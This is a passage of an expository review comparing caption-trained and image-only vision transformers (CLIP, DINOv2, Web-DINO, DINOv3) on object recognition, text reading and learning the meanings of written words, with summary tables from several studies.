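Mahner and colleagues compared nine transformers trained on the same images, so the images can't explain any difference between them. Several teams have run similar experiments since 2021, and most measured how well a network's output serves some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or answering a question about it. These measurements are evidence about whole representations rather than single neurons. They are still relevant to the role of captions, because if a network trained without captions does equally well on drawings or written words, captions aren't necessary for whatever the task requires.

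### Recognizing objects in photographs

In *SLIP*, Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021) trained transformers of three sizes on about 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. Some models learned with CLIP's objective, some with the image-only SimCLR objective, and some with both at once (SLIP). The team tested every model on ImageNet both by training a linear classifier on the frozen network's output and by fine-tuning, which uses ImageNet's labels to adjust all of the network's weights. Models of the two larger sizes had the following accuracies, in percent.

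| Training method | Linear classifier, base size | Linear classifier, large size | Fine-tuning, base size | Fine-tuning, large size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.5 | 70.5 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| SimCLR | 64.0 | 66.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| SLIP | 72.1 | 76.0 | 82.6 | 84.2 |

CLIP did better than SimCLR with the linear classifier but worse after fine-tuning. Captions therefore seem to have made object categories easier to find as directions in the output, without making the network a better starting point for further training.

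The choice of training images had a larger effect than the captions. Training the base-sized SimCLR model on ImageNet's photographs instead of Flickr's raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 10.5 points to 74.5%, while adding captions had raised it by only 2.5 points. Some of the 10.5-point gain is unsurprising, since the test also used ImageNet, but it shows how much the training images could affect a comparison of CLIP with an ImageNet-trained DINO.

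In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) matched CLIP and SimCLR more closely. The two methods have nearly the same loss, except that SimCLR replaces the caption's vector tᵢ with the vector of a second, differently altered copy of image i. The team used a ResNet-50 as the image encoder for both methods and altered the images in the same ways. When they used only CLIP's usual resizing and cropping, its average accuracy fell by 10%. Some differences remained. For example, CLIP needs a separate text encoder, and SimCLR had twice as many wrong matches to reject in each batch.

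After training, they froze the networks and trained linear classifiers for twelve other datasets. The average accuracies, in percent, depended heavily on the captions.

| Training pictures | SimCLR | CLIP, one original caption per picture | CLIP, five captions per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (about 120,000) | 56.0 | 57.5 | 61.3 |
| Conceptual Captions (100,000) | 55.9 | 53.1 | 57.8 |
| Flickr (100,000) | 55.5 | 34.7 | 58.8 |

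Paid annotators wrote all the COCO captions and had to describe what was important in the picture. People who post pictures on Flickr seldom do this, because anyone can see what the picture shows. For the last column, a captioning model wrote the captions for the other two datasets. Even one of these captions per picture raised CLIP's score on the Flickr pictures from 34.7% to 54.8%.

As the number of pictures grew, CLIP trained on the original captions overtook SimCLR on all three datasets, at roughly 50,000 pictures for COCO, 200,000 for Conceptual Captions and 500,000 for Flickr. SimCLR improved only slightly with more pictures, so Santurkar and colleagues concluded that in some cases no number of extra pictures would make up for missing captions. However, their largest training set had two million pictures.

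The captions that helped most in these tests were poorly suited to producing a Spider-Man neuron. COCO's annotators were told not to use proper names, and Conceptual Captions has general terms in place of names, such as "pop artist" for "Justin Timberlake". A model can't learn a celebrity's name from captions like these. How much captions help a model recognize objects is therefore a poor guide to how much they help it connect people or characters to their names.

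*Data or Language Supervision*, by Liu and colleagues, is the closest comparison of CLIP and DINO themselves. Both models were trained on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images. Both were base-sized transformers and went through the images 20 times with the same optimizer and learning rate. Linear classifiers on the frozen networks had the following accuracies, in percent.

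| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Stanford Cars (models of car) | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB (species of bird) | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flowers (kinds of flower) | 78.7 | 80.7 |

The equal scores on ImageNet suggest that captions add little for broad categories when the pictures are the same. The team concluded that captions help with fine distinctions, which fits the results for cars and birds but not those for flowers. Web captions may name car models and bird species more often than kinds of flower, though the team did not test this explanation. These tests all concern the lowest grade of abstraction.

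### From photographs to drawings

OpenAI's CLIP loses much less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers do on unusual test pictures, such as sketches. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why. They found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. For 94% of these, the text included the name of the photograph's class. The team could therefore train one ResNet-50 with captions and another with class labels on the same photographs.

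They tested the models on several sets of unusual pictures, including black-and-white sketches and a collection of artworks and other renditions. A better ImageNet classifier usually does better on sketches too, so the team corrected for this with a measure called effective robustness:

ρ = s − β(a)

Here a is the model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, s is its accuracy on the unusual pictures, and β(a) is the accuracy on the unusual pictures expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same a. For example, if ImageNet-trained models that score 60% on ImageNet usually score 25% on sketches, then a model that scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on sketches has an effective robustness of 15 points.

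The caption-trained models were no more robust in this sense than the label-trained ones, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Training on the Flickr text also made ordinary recognition worse. The label-trained model reached 48.7% on ImageNet, while the best model trained on the Flickr text reached 31.5%. A model trained on captions of the form "a photo of a payphone" reached 50.5%.

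This is weak evidence about drawings, because the model that reached 31.5% on ImageNet classified 2.7% of the sketches correctly. With scores this low, a benefit from captions would be hard to detect. The training set also consisted mostly of photographs, and a shared caption can lead a model to represent a photograph and a drawing of a spider similarly only if the training images include both.

A second experiment used a more varied set of pictures, the same 15 million from Flickr that Mu and colleagues had used. Fang and colleagues took a SimCLR model trained on these pictures without captions and fine-tuned it to classify the 1.7 million whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. The fine-tuned model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the unusual pictures, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. The two models had similar effective robustness.

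The team concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from the variety of its training images rather than from language. Full captions do seem unnecessary for this level of abstraction, but the experiment doesn't show that images alone are enough, because the class labels came from the captions. A photograph and a cartoon that both had "spider" in their titles could get the same label, which would teach the network to treat them alike.

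### Pictures that CLIP and DINO group differently

Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of training pictures that were similar in one of their two models but not in the other. In one group, the similarity was above 0.8 in CLIP and below 0.5 in DINO, and in the other group it was the reverse. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same writing, even when they differed in style. Pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or visual style. The colour result is surprising because DINO's usual training randomly changes the colours of the pictures.

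These examples suggest that captions push a network towards grouping pictures by subject. However, a similarity of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both models. Because the researchers searched for disagreements between the models, the examples also can't show how often they group ordinary pictures differently.

The team also measured the average similarity between images that each contained a different letter or digit. It was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the characters more clearly. They took this as evidence that CLIP is more sensitive to meaning, but a network can tell "A" from "B" by shape alone. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the average was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. They interpreted this as greater sensitivity to patterns in DINO, but a difference of 0.019 is weak evidence for that.

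None of these tests paired a thing with its written name. CLIP could represent two T-shirts printed with "spider" similarly because the letters match. A more revealing test would compare a photograph of a spider with a picture of the word "spider" and with pictures of unrelated words of similar length and spelling.

### Reading the text in a picture

To test reading, Liu and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model, Vicuna-7B, and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. On two sets of questions that involve text in images, the CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version scored 40.0%. The two scored nearly the same on general questions, on reasoning, and on documents and charts.

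The size of the gap depended on the language model. With the newer Qwen2-7B in place of Vicuna, the scores for text were 51.4% and 47.6%, a gap about half as large as before. But CLIP now led by almost four points on general questions, where the two encoders had been level. The score therefore depends on both what an encoder's output contains and how well a particular language model can use it.

The training set was also small, as the team acknowledged. Its ten million pictures were one fortieth of the number OpenAI used for CLIP. OpenAI included at most 20,000 pairs per search term, so a random fortieth of its collection would have about 500 for the most common terms and far fewer for rare ones. A DINO model that fails to connect a character to his name after so few pictures might learn to with more.

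*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, using two billion pictures from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's training data. The team trained CLIP models on the pictures and captions, and used the DINOv2 method to train Web-DINO models on the pictures alone. The models had between one and seven billion parameters and were trained on each picture once. The team then froze each encoder, attached it to the language model Llama-3 8B, and trained the language model to answer questions about pictures.

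The evaluation covered 16 sets of questions, four of which tested the ability to read charts, documents and other text. The table below gives the average scores.

| Parameters | All questions, Web-DINO | All questions, CLIP | Reading, Web-DINO | Reading, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 |
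| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

Web-DINO improved steadily with size while CLIP did not, and Web-DINO had the higher overall average at five billion parameters and above. CLIP's lead in reading shrank from 13 points to 4 as the models grew. Training the largest Web-DINO on eight billion pictures, counting repeats, raised its reading score to 39.4 and closed the gap with a CLIP model of the same size.

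These results fit the weaker claim about captions better than the stronger one. Captions made reading much easier to learn for small models, but large models could do without them. They also cast doubt on the conclusion that extra pictures can't replace captions. SimCLR had stopped improving within two million pictures, but Web-DINO was still getting better at reading after billions. (The two studies measured different skills, so they don't contradict each other directly.)

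The variety of the pictures mattered as much as the size of the model. Web-DINO models trained only on ImageNet scored about 46 overall, whether they had one billion parameters or five. The image-only training method mattered too. Masked autoencoders trained on the two billion pictures scored higher on reading than Web-DINO models of the same size (32.7 against 30.2 at five billion parameters), but did worse on other questions. Predicting hidden pixels may reward a network for tracking the exact shapes of letters.

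Some differences between the models' training remain. Fan and colleagues used each method's standard settings, so CLIP's batches were more than ten times as large as Web-DINO's. They also left uncurated images for future work.

### Training on pictures that contain writing

Fan and colleagues suspected that Web-DINO learned to read from the text in its training images. To test this, they used a small vision-language model to select images with readable text, which made up 50.3% of the two billion training images. They also used a stricter question to select charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3%. They trained new two-billion-parameter models on each selection, repeating images so that every model processed two billion images in total.

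| Training | Charts | Text recognition | Text in photographs | Documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO, all pictures | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, pictures with text | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts, tables and documents | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 | 40.4 |
| CLIP, all pictures | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 | 36.1 |

Web-DINO's design and amount of training stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the selection of pictures. With the strictest selection, a model trained only on images had a higher average score than a CLIP model of the same size. Its lead came mostly from charts and documents, the kinds of picture it had trained on, and CLIP remained ahead on text recognition. Training CLIP on the selected pictures might have improved its reading too, but the team did not try this.

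This supports the idea that embedded text can replace captions for learning to read, but it doesn't show whether such text can connect the word "spider" to the animal. A zoo sign can show both the word and the animal, while a document full of words may contain no pictures of the things they name. The team increased the proportion of pictures with writing but did not try removing those pictures.

A model can answer questions about text in images without such a connection in its image encoder. The encoder only has to keep different strings of letters apart, and the language model can then supply their meanings. For example, a system could correctly name the animal mentioned on a T-shirt even if its image encoder represents "spider" only as a sequence of shapes. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested word meaning directly in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* and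 found that the one-billion-parameter Web-DINO did about as badly as an untrained network. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) lists supervision, the mix of training pictures and scale as possible causes of such connections, but leaves the question open.

### Does a better text encoder help?

Goh and colleagues suggested that inverse grounding explains CLIP's abstract features. If so, a text encoder that already understands language should make the image encoder more abstract. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP's text encoder with a frozen Vicuna-7B. Freezing it prevented the adaptation to the image encoder that can ordinarily occur during training, so only the image side could adjust.

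The average score on their questions about pictures was 40.5% with Vicuna and 41.4% with the standard CLIP. It was 40.8% when they used the loss from SigLIP, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch instead of comparing all the candidates in a batch. Fang and colleagues had similarly found that starting training with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP made their models more accurate on ImageNet but did not increase their effective robustness, whether or not they froze the encoder.

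These results count slightly against inverse grounding, but neither team measured abstraction directly. An image encoder could gain a neuron for Christmas or Spider-Man without getting better at questions about charts, so such questions might not reveal the change.

### What equal accuracy can hide

*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) illustrates this problem by comparing captions with labels. The researchers trained two identical transformers, one to classify pictures and the other to produce captions with the help of a frozen language model. They then trained both on fine-grained classification, estimated which parts of each picture had contributed to the answer, and compared these with hand-marked parts of birds. They found differences between the two kinds of training that accuracy alone did not show. But both networks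 had learned from information that people supplied, and the method examines how a whole network reaches an answer rather than what its neurons respond to.

Accuracy is an even less reliable guide to neurons. Bau and colleagues' random rotation removed most of a layer's concept detectors, but the network kept nearly all of its accuracy after retraining. The CLIP and DINO models that scored equally on ImageNet could likewise have very different numbers of neurons for ImageNet's categories. CLIP's 20-point lead on cars doesn't show that it has a neuron for any model of car, because a linear classifier can combine the activations of many neurons.

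Experiments that trained CLIP and image-only models on the same pictures show that captions are not necessary for recognizing common objects or for learning to read text well enough to answer questions about it. But the teams did not report testing single neurons or sparse features with photographs, drawings and written names, so these experiments don't show how captions affect the number of neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name.

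## Can a model trained only on images learn what written words mean?

Web-DINO's reading scores don't show whether its image encoder connects words to meanings, because the attached language model could have supplied the meanings. To find out, researchers have to examine the encoder's output directly. Connecting written words to meanings is the hardest test for image-only training, because captions are the most obvious source of that knowledge.

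### How captions teach CLIP to read

Captions on the web often repeat words that are visible in the picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) calls these parrot captions, and one of its examples repeats the wording of a graphic about habits for "swim parents". Such captions strongly reward CLIP for recognizing written words during training, because doing so makes it easier to pick the right caption out of a large batch. If inverse grounding works as Goh and colleagues suggested, the image encoder should also learn from the text encoder to place images of written words with related meanings close together.

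In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on captions abruptly became able to read text in images after long training, while their recognition of what the pictures showed improved gradually from the start. Matching images with rendered text took even longer. An image-only model might likewise fail a reading test just because its training was too short.

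*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) reports that the image encoder of a fully trained CLIP can match a picture of a class name to photographs of that class. But a learned projection, which keeps some directions in the encoder's output and discards others, can separate what is written in a picture from what the picture shows. A picture of the word "spider" and a photograph of a spider therefore seem to share some directions and differ along others.

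A model can also perform well with written words mostly by using their spelling. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) used two kinds of word pair to test models trained on images and text. Synonyms look different but share a meaning, while paronyms look alike but differ in meaning. The models separated meanings better in their later layers, but most of this improvement came from telling similar spellings apart. Meanings separated clearly only in the final block of layers.

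### Early tests of image-only models

The first results for image-only models were negative. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, Wang and Ma found that the meaning of words written over a picture had no effect on DINOv2's predictions.

Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, developed a method for finding groups of pictures that one model puts together and another does not. For n pictures, they compute a table of similarities for each model, K₁ and K₂, and take the difference:

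Λ = (K₁ − K₂) / n

They then calculate the eigenvectors of Λ. Each eigenvector is a list of weights, one per picture. Multiplying it by Λ only rescales it, by a factor called its eigenvalue. Suppose there are four pictures, two of dogs and two of cats, with a word written on each. CLIP gives a similarity of 1 to pairs of pictures with the same word and 0 to other pairs, while DINOv2 gives 1 to pairs showing the same animal and 0 to other pairs. K₁ − K₂ is then as follows.

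| | Dog, "tea" | Dog, "sofa" | Cat, "tea" | Cat, "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, "tea" | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, "sofa" | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat, "tea" | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cat, "sofa" | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Multiplying this table by the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) gives twice those weights, so after division by 4 the eigenvalue is 0.5. These weights separate "tea" from "sofa", and the positive eigenvalue means CLIP makes this grouping more strongly than DINOv2. The weights (1, 1, −1, −1) separate dogs from cats and have an eigenvalue of −0.5, so DINOv2 makes that grouping more strongly.

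Jalali and colleagues applied the method to photographs from ten ImageNet classes after writing various class names on them. In each model's four strongest groupings, CLIP grouped the photographs by the added word and DINOv2 grouped them by what they showed. The team also trained CLIP further to make its similarities between images more like DINOv2's. After this training, CLIP grouped the photographs by their content, and its ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier rose from 67.2% to 73.9%.

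Both studies showed the word together with a picture, so if a model encoded the meaning of "sofa" only weakly, a large photograph of a dog could easily hide it. Jalali and colleagues' method also looks for the largest differences between two models, so it can't show that words have no effect on DINOv2. A more sensitive test would have to remove the photograph's contribution.

### Isolating what a written word contributes

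Gjølbye and colleagues designed such a test and applied it to fourteen transformers. Eleven had learned from images alone: three masked autoencoders, three DINOv2 models, the one-billion-parameter Web-DINO, and four sizes of DINOv3 (B, L, H and 7B). DINOv3-7B learned by self-distillation, and the three smaller DINOv3 models learned by imitating it. Two more models, CLIP-B and SigLIP2-B, had learned from captions. The last was an untrained network with random weights, included as a baseline for the results that visual resemblance alone can produce.

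The vocabulary had 1,481 lower-case words and names and 80 pseudowords. The team drew each one on the same 96 photographs, none of which contained writing. The font, size, colour and vertical position of the lettering varied between photographs but were the same for every word on a given photograph.

For each image with a word, they made a control image with a scrambled patch in place of the letters. A Fourier transform describes a pattern as a sum of waves. Shifting these waves at random while roughly preserving their strengths gives a patch with similar contrast and texture but no readable letters. If f is the encoder's output, xₛ + w is photograph s with the word w on it, and xₛ + w̃ₛ is its control, then the word's average effect is

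d(w) = (1/96) Σₛ [ f(xₛ + w) − f(xₛ + w̃ₛ) ].

The photograph appears in both terms, so most of its effect cancels out. Subtracting the average effect of everything in the vocabulary V then gives the word direction:

τ(w) = d(w) − (1/|V|) Σᵥ d(v)

The second subtraction matters because every word's effect includes the effect of adding any writing at all to a picture. Suppose a network has only two outputs and the vocabulary has three words, with average effects of (10, 2) for "germany", (10, 1) for "berlin" and (10, −3) for "teapot". The cosine between "germany" and "teapot" is 0.88, so they look closely related. Subtracting the average of the three, (10, 0), leaves (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, −3), so "germany" and "berlin" point the same way and "teapot" points the opposite way.

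In the real models, this shared effect made up a median of 88% of the average squared length of d(w). It was 93% in the largest DINOv2 model and only 27% in CLIP-B, so CLIP's response to writing depends far more on which word is written.

Related words could look alike because of similar spelling, so the team excluded pairs that were forms of the same word, such as a verb and a noun derived from it. The remaining pairs shared hardly more letters than random pairs of the same lengths. Before comparing categories of words, the team sorted the words into four groups by spelling, with equal numbers from each category in every group, so a word's spelling group gave no information about its category.

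### Capitals, brands and synonyms

The team then checked which word directions were closest by cosine. For each of 60 countries, they checked whether its capital was among the ten nearest of the other 1,560 vocabulary items. They ran similar tests with 150 synonyms, such as "torch" and "flashlight", and with 150 lookalikes that differ by one letter, such as "torch" and "touch". For nouns and brand names, they measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category or industry. The results below are percentages.

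| Model | Capitals | Synonyms | Lookalikes | Nouns, same category | Brands, same industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 60.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| DINOv3-H | 60.0 | 6.0 | 60.7 | 26.9 | 35.1 |
| DINOv3-L | 11.7 | 1.3 | 82.0 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.3 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion | 0.0 | 0.7 | 54.7 | 18.7 | 16.7 |
| DINOv2, largest | 0.0 | 1.3 | 36.7 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
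| Masked autoencoder, largest | 1.7 | 0.7 | 55.3 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| CLIP-B | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.3 | 29.7 | 34.3 |
| SigLIP2-B | 18.3 | 6.0 | 94.7 | 31.8 | 29.9 |
| Untrained | 1.7 | 0.7 | 33.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Chance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 16.4 | 16.2 |

In the two largest DINOv3 models, 36 of the 60 countries had their capital among their nearest neighbours. In DINOv3-H, the closest words to "germany" were "berlin", "vienna" and "edelweiss". In the largest DINOv2 model, the closest words were "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken". "Porsche" was closest to "ferrari" in both large DINOv3 models. Logo lettering can't explain this, because the team wrote all the words in the same ordinary fonts.

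These results also make the earlier findings about DINOv2 more convincing. The studies by Wang and Ma and by Jalali and colleagues could have missed a weak effect, but here DINOv2 did no better than an untrained network even when the photograph's contribution was mostly gone.

The large DINOv3 models did about as well as CLIP-B on capitals, nouns and brands. Their lead on capitals is three countries, which is within the margin of error. When the task was reversed, to find the country from its capital, both DINOv3 models did worse and CLIP-B did better. The comparison also favors image-only training because its models are deeper. DINOv3-H has 32 layers and DINOv3-7B has 40, while CLIP-B has 12. DINOv3-B, which has the same number of layers and the same width as CLIP-B, found no capitals. Captions may therefore let a small network learn what only much larger networks have so far learned from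 images alone.

SigLIP2-B also learned from captions but found only 18% of the capitals, so training on captions doesn't guarantee this kind of knowledge. However, the team averaged SigLIP2-B's patch tokens instead of using the attention layer that normally combines them, so the model's usual output may contain more information about capitals.

All the vision models were poor at identifying synonyms, whereas three versions of Qwen3-Embedding, a model that represents text as vectors, found 69–74% of them when given the words as text. Even the best vision models grouped words more by appearance than by meaning. The lookalike was closer than the synonym for 136 of the 150 words in DINOv3-H and 137 in CLIP-B, but for only 26 in the largest Qwen3 model. After correction for multiple tests, no vision model reliably placed synonyms closer than antonyms. A model that places "brave" as close to "cowardly"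 as to "bold" may represent the topic the words share but not their meanings.

The team also compared concrete words with abstract ones, counting a synonym as found if either word in the pair led to the other.

| Model | Synonyms found for 75 concrete words | Synonyms found for 75 abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 17 | 5 |
| DINOv3-H | 14 | 3 |
| CLIP-B | 15 | 17 |
| Largest Qwen3 model | 53 | 65 |

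The DINOv3 models found as many synonyms as CLIP-B for concrete words but far fewer for abstract ones. One would expect this if image-only models learn words largely from the things shown beside them, while models trained with captions also learn words for things that can't be photographed. But the numbers are small, and the team did not correct these particular tests for multiple comparisons.

In another experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues put two words in the same picture. "Input" and "sound" together suggest "microphone", while "sound" alone could equally suggest "speaker". They measured whether adding each word moved each model's output towards the target and away from its rivals. Only CLIP-B benefited reliably from both words. The DINOv3 models showed some sign of using the narrower clue, "sound", but not the broader one, "input". CLIP-B could have this advantage because captions contain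 phrases as well as single words, but the experiment used only twelve sets of words.

### From the word "tiger" to photographs of tigers

Related words could be close together in a network that doesn't connect them to the things they refer to. For example, "tiger" might be near "lion" only because the two words often appear on the same signs. The team therefore tested whether the directions for 200 ImageNet class names pointed towards photographs of the things they name.

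For "tiger", the test works as follows.

1. Average the encoder's output over about 50 photographs of tigers, then subtract the average for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The result is the visual direction for tigers.
2. Draw the word "tiger" on the 96 background photographs, subtract the outputs for the scrambled controls, and average the differences. Then subtract the average for all 200 class names. The result is the word direction.
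3. Calculate the cosine between the two directions.
4. Rank all 1,000 visual directions by their cosine with the word direction, and see where tigers come.

Suppose again that the encoder has two outputs. If the average output is (7, 4) for tigers and (4, 0) for all classes, the visual direction is the difference, (3, 4). If the average effect is (2.2, 0.1) for the word "tiger" and (1.0, 0.6) for all the names, the word direction is (1.2, −0.5). The cosine between the two directions is (3 × 1.2 − 4 × 0.5) / (5 × 1.3), or about 0.25.

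If a model had only two outputs, a cosine of 0.25 could easily be a coincidence. DINOv3-H has 1,280 outputs, and if its directions were spread evenly, random pairs would usually have cosines within about 0.03 of zero. To avoid relying on that assumption, the team randomly reassigned classes to names 2,000 times. The average cosine in DINOv3-H was significantly higher with the correct names (p < 0.001).

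| Model | Average cosine | Class among the ten nearest to its name | Name among the ten nearest to its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 0.120 | 32.5% | 40.5% |
| DINOv3-H | 0.234 | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| DINOv3-L | 0.025 | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion | 0.001 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| DINOv2, largest | 0.001 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| CLIP-B | 0.237 | 85.5% | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.184 | 63.0% | 73.5% |
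| Untrained | 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Chance | 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |

In DINOv3-H, more than half of the names were closest to the correct class out of all 1,000. This is strong evidence that a model can connect a written word to the thing it names without learning from captions.

CLIP-B ranked the correct class among the top ten much more often than DINOv3-H, although their average cosines were almost the same. One reason may be that the cosines varied more from name to name in DINOv3-H than in CLIP-B. The reported standard errors imply standard deviations of about 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. DINOv3-H probably connects some names strongly and others hardly at all, while CLIP-B's connections are more even.

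The connection could be trivial if the photographs of tigers contained the word "tiger". To rule this out, the team recalculated the visual directions using only photographs in which a text detector found no writing. The average cosine for DINOv3-H fell only from 0.234 to 0.230. Some names also happened to appear on a background that showed the thing they name, but excluding that background changed the average for those names by less than 0.006.

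The connection forms very late in the network. The average cosine was only 0.041 four layers before the end of DINOv3-H and 0.036 one layer before the end of CLIP-B. This resembles the late separation of meanings that Wang and Ma found in models trained on images and text.

None of this shows that DINOv3-H has a tiger neuron. The word direction and the visual direction both combine all 1,280 entries of the class token, and the team did not report testing each entry separately. Without a step like ReLU acting on those entries, a shared direction doesn't have to line up with any single one. The two directions are also mostly different. Their cosine is 0.234, so less than a quarter of one direction's length lies along the other. The same is true of CLIP-B.

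### Adding captions afterwards

Gjølbye and colleagues also trained ten of the eleven image-only models further on captions, leaving out DINOv3-7B. They used a CLIP-style loss to match photographs to the output of a frozen text encoder. In a second version, a synthesizer read the captions aloud and a frozen speech encoder replaced the text encoder. The captions came from COCO, whose annotators had described everyday photographs.

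The team excluded every photograph in which the detector found writing, because captions often transcribe it and the models could have learned the words from those captions. About 461,000 captions remained. The models could learn more about objects from these, but had almost no chance to learn which object a written word refers to.

Training with captions substantially changed only DINOv3-H. With four images per word instead of 96, the proportion of synonyms it found rose from about 2% before this training to 11% after training with written captions and 8% with spoken ones. It also grouped nouns by category more often. On both measures, DINOv3-H did better with four images per word after training with written captions than it had with 96 before caption training.

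One possible explanation is that DINOv3-H already connected words to objects, so reorganizing its representation of objects also improved its representation of words. The other nine models had much weaker connections or none, so they had little to improve. But the researchers could not tell whether the captions had made existing knowledge easier to find or taught the model something new.

DINOv3-H became worse at finding capitals. Captions of everyday photographs probably rarely mention countries and their capitals, so training on such captions may have done little to preserve what the model had learned about them. After training with written captions, however, the drop was smaller than the standard deviation across fonts and positions (10 percentage points), so it may be due to chance.

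### What DINOv3 learned from

Image-only training can still involve language if people use captions or labels to choose the pictures. *DINOv3* (2025) describes how the developers started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and built the training set from several sources.

- They used DINOv2 to sort the pictures into clusters and sampled evenly across these, which gave 1.689 billion pictures.
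- They retrieved more pictures that resembled those in selected existing datasets.
- They added some public datasets in full, including two versions of ImageNet and a collection of street scenes.

None of these steps, as described, uses captions or class labels. But people had collected ImageNet's photographs to illustrate named categories, so language influenced what appeared in the training images. One tenth of the training used batches containing only photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet. Over a million steps of 4,096 images each, that tenth amounts to about 410 million viewings, or roughly 320 per photograph. DINOv3 was therefore trained unusually heavily on the 1,000 classes that supplied the 200 names in the tiger test.

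Training on pictures chosen to show things that have names may help a model form clear visual directions, but it doesn't connect those directions to words. *DINOv2* (2023) describes a similar selection process, in which the developers retrieved web pictures that resembled those in ImageNet and other curated datasets. The resulting model still failed every test of word meaning.

The writing in the pictures is a more likely source of the word meanings. Instagram users often add words to their photographs. A model can learn to connect the word "tiger" to the animal from a photograph of a tiger with the word written across it, or from one that includes a zoo sign. It can also learn to connect "Berlin" to "Germany" from a travel poster that contains both words, even if the poster shows neither place. Language models learn much of what they know about words from such co-occurrences in text. An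 image-only model that learns this way is still learning from language, even though it is trained without captions.

The evidence suggests that DINOv3 may learn what written words mean both from the things that appear beside them and from the other words that appear with them. Its better results with concrete synonyms fit the first explanation. Its knowledge of capitals fits the second, since no photograph shows that Berlin is Germany's capital. Gjølbye and colleagues consider both explanations possible but did not test either, which would require training a new model on pictures without writing.

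Embedded text can't be the whole explanation either. About half of Web-DINO's two billion training pictures contained readable text, according to Fan and colleagues' filter, yet the Web-DINO model in these tests did no better than an untrained network. Its training was shorter, at about two billion image viewings compared with roughly four billion in the main phase of DINOv3-7B's training. Its pictures also came from a different source, and fewer of them may have had words next to the things they name.

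The size of the tested network doesn't explain the difference, because Web-DINO and the largest DINOv2 model each have at least a billion parameters and both failed. But perhaps only a very large network can learn what written words mean from images, and smaller networks can then copy it. DINOv3-7B has 6.7 billion parameters, and the other two models that showed some knowledge of word meaning, DINOv3-H and DINOv3-L, learned by imitating it. A Web-DINO model with seven billion parameters would be a good test of this idea. Fan and colleagues trained one, but Gjølbye and colleagues tested only the one-billion version.

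All the positive results therefore come from a single model and others trained to imitate it, in an October 2026 study that has no known independent replication. DINOv3-H learned from DINOv3-7B, yet it scored roughly twice as high when the team compared words with photographs. The two did about equally well when the team compared words with each other. The researchers could not explain this pattern. They ran DINOv3-7B at lower numerical precision than the other models, but that seems unlikely to be the cause, since it should have hurt the comparisons between words as well.

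## What do multimodal neurons in text-only transformers show?

Language models offer the reverse test, because many of them learn about horses and churches from text alone. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) found neurons in one such model that respond to features of pictures and make related words more likely. They called these multimodal neurons, the name Goh and colleagues had used for neurons in CLIP, but the two sets of neurons are in different kinds of networks and do different things.

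In 1688, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a blind person who gained sight would recognize by eye the objects they knew only by touch. The team compared their experiment to this question. A 2011 study of people who had undergone sight-restoring surgery found that they could not at first but learned to within days. A text-only model is similar in that it can't use pictures until someone trains a connection.

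### How a picture enters a language model

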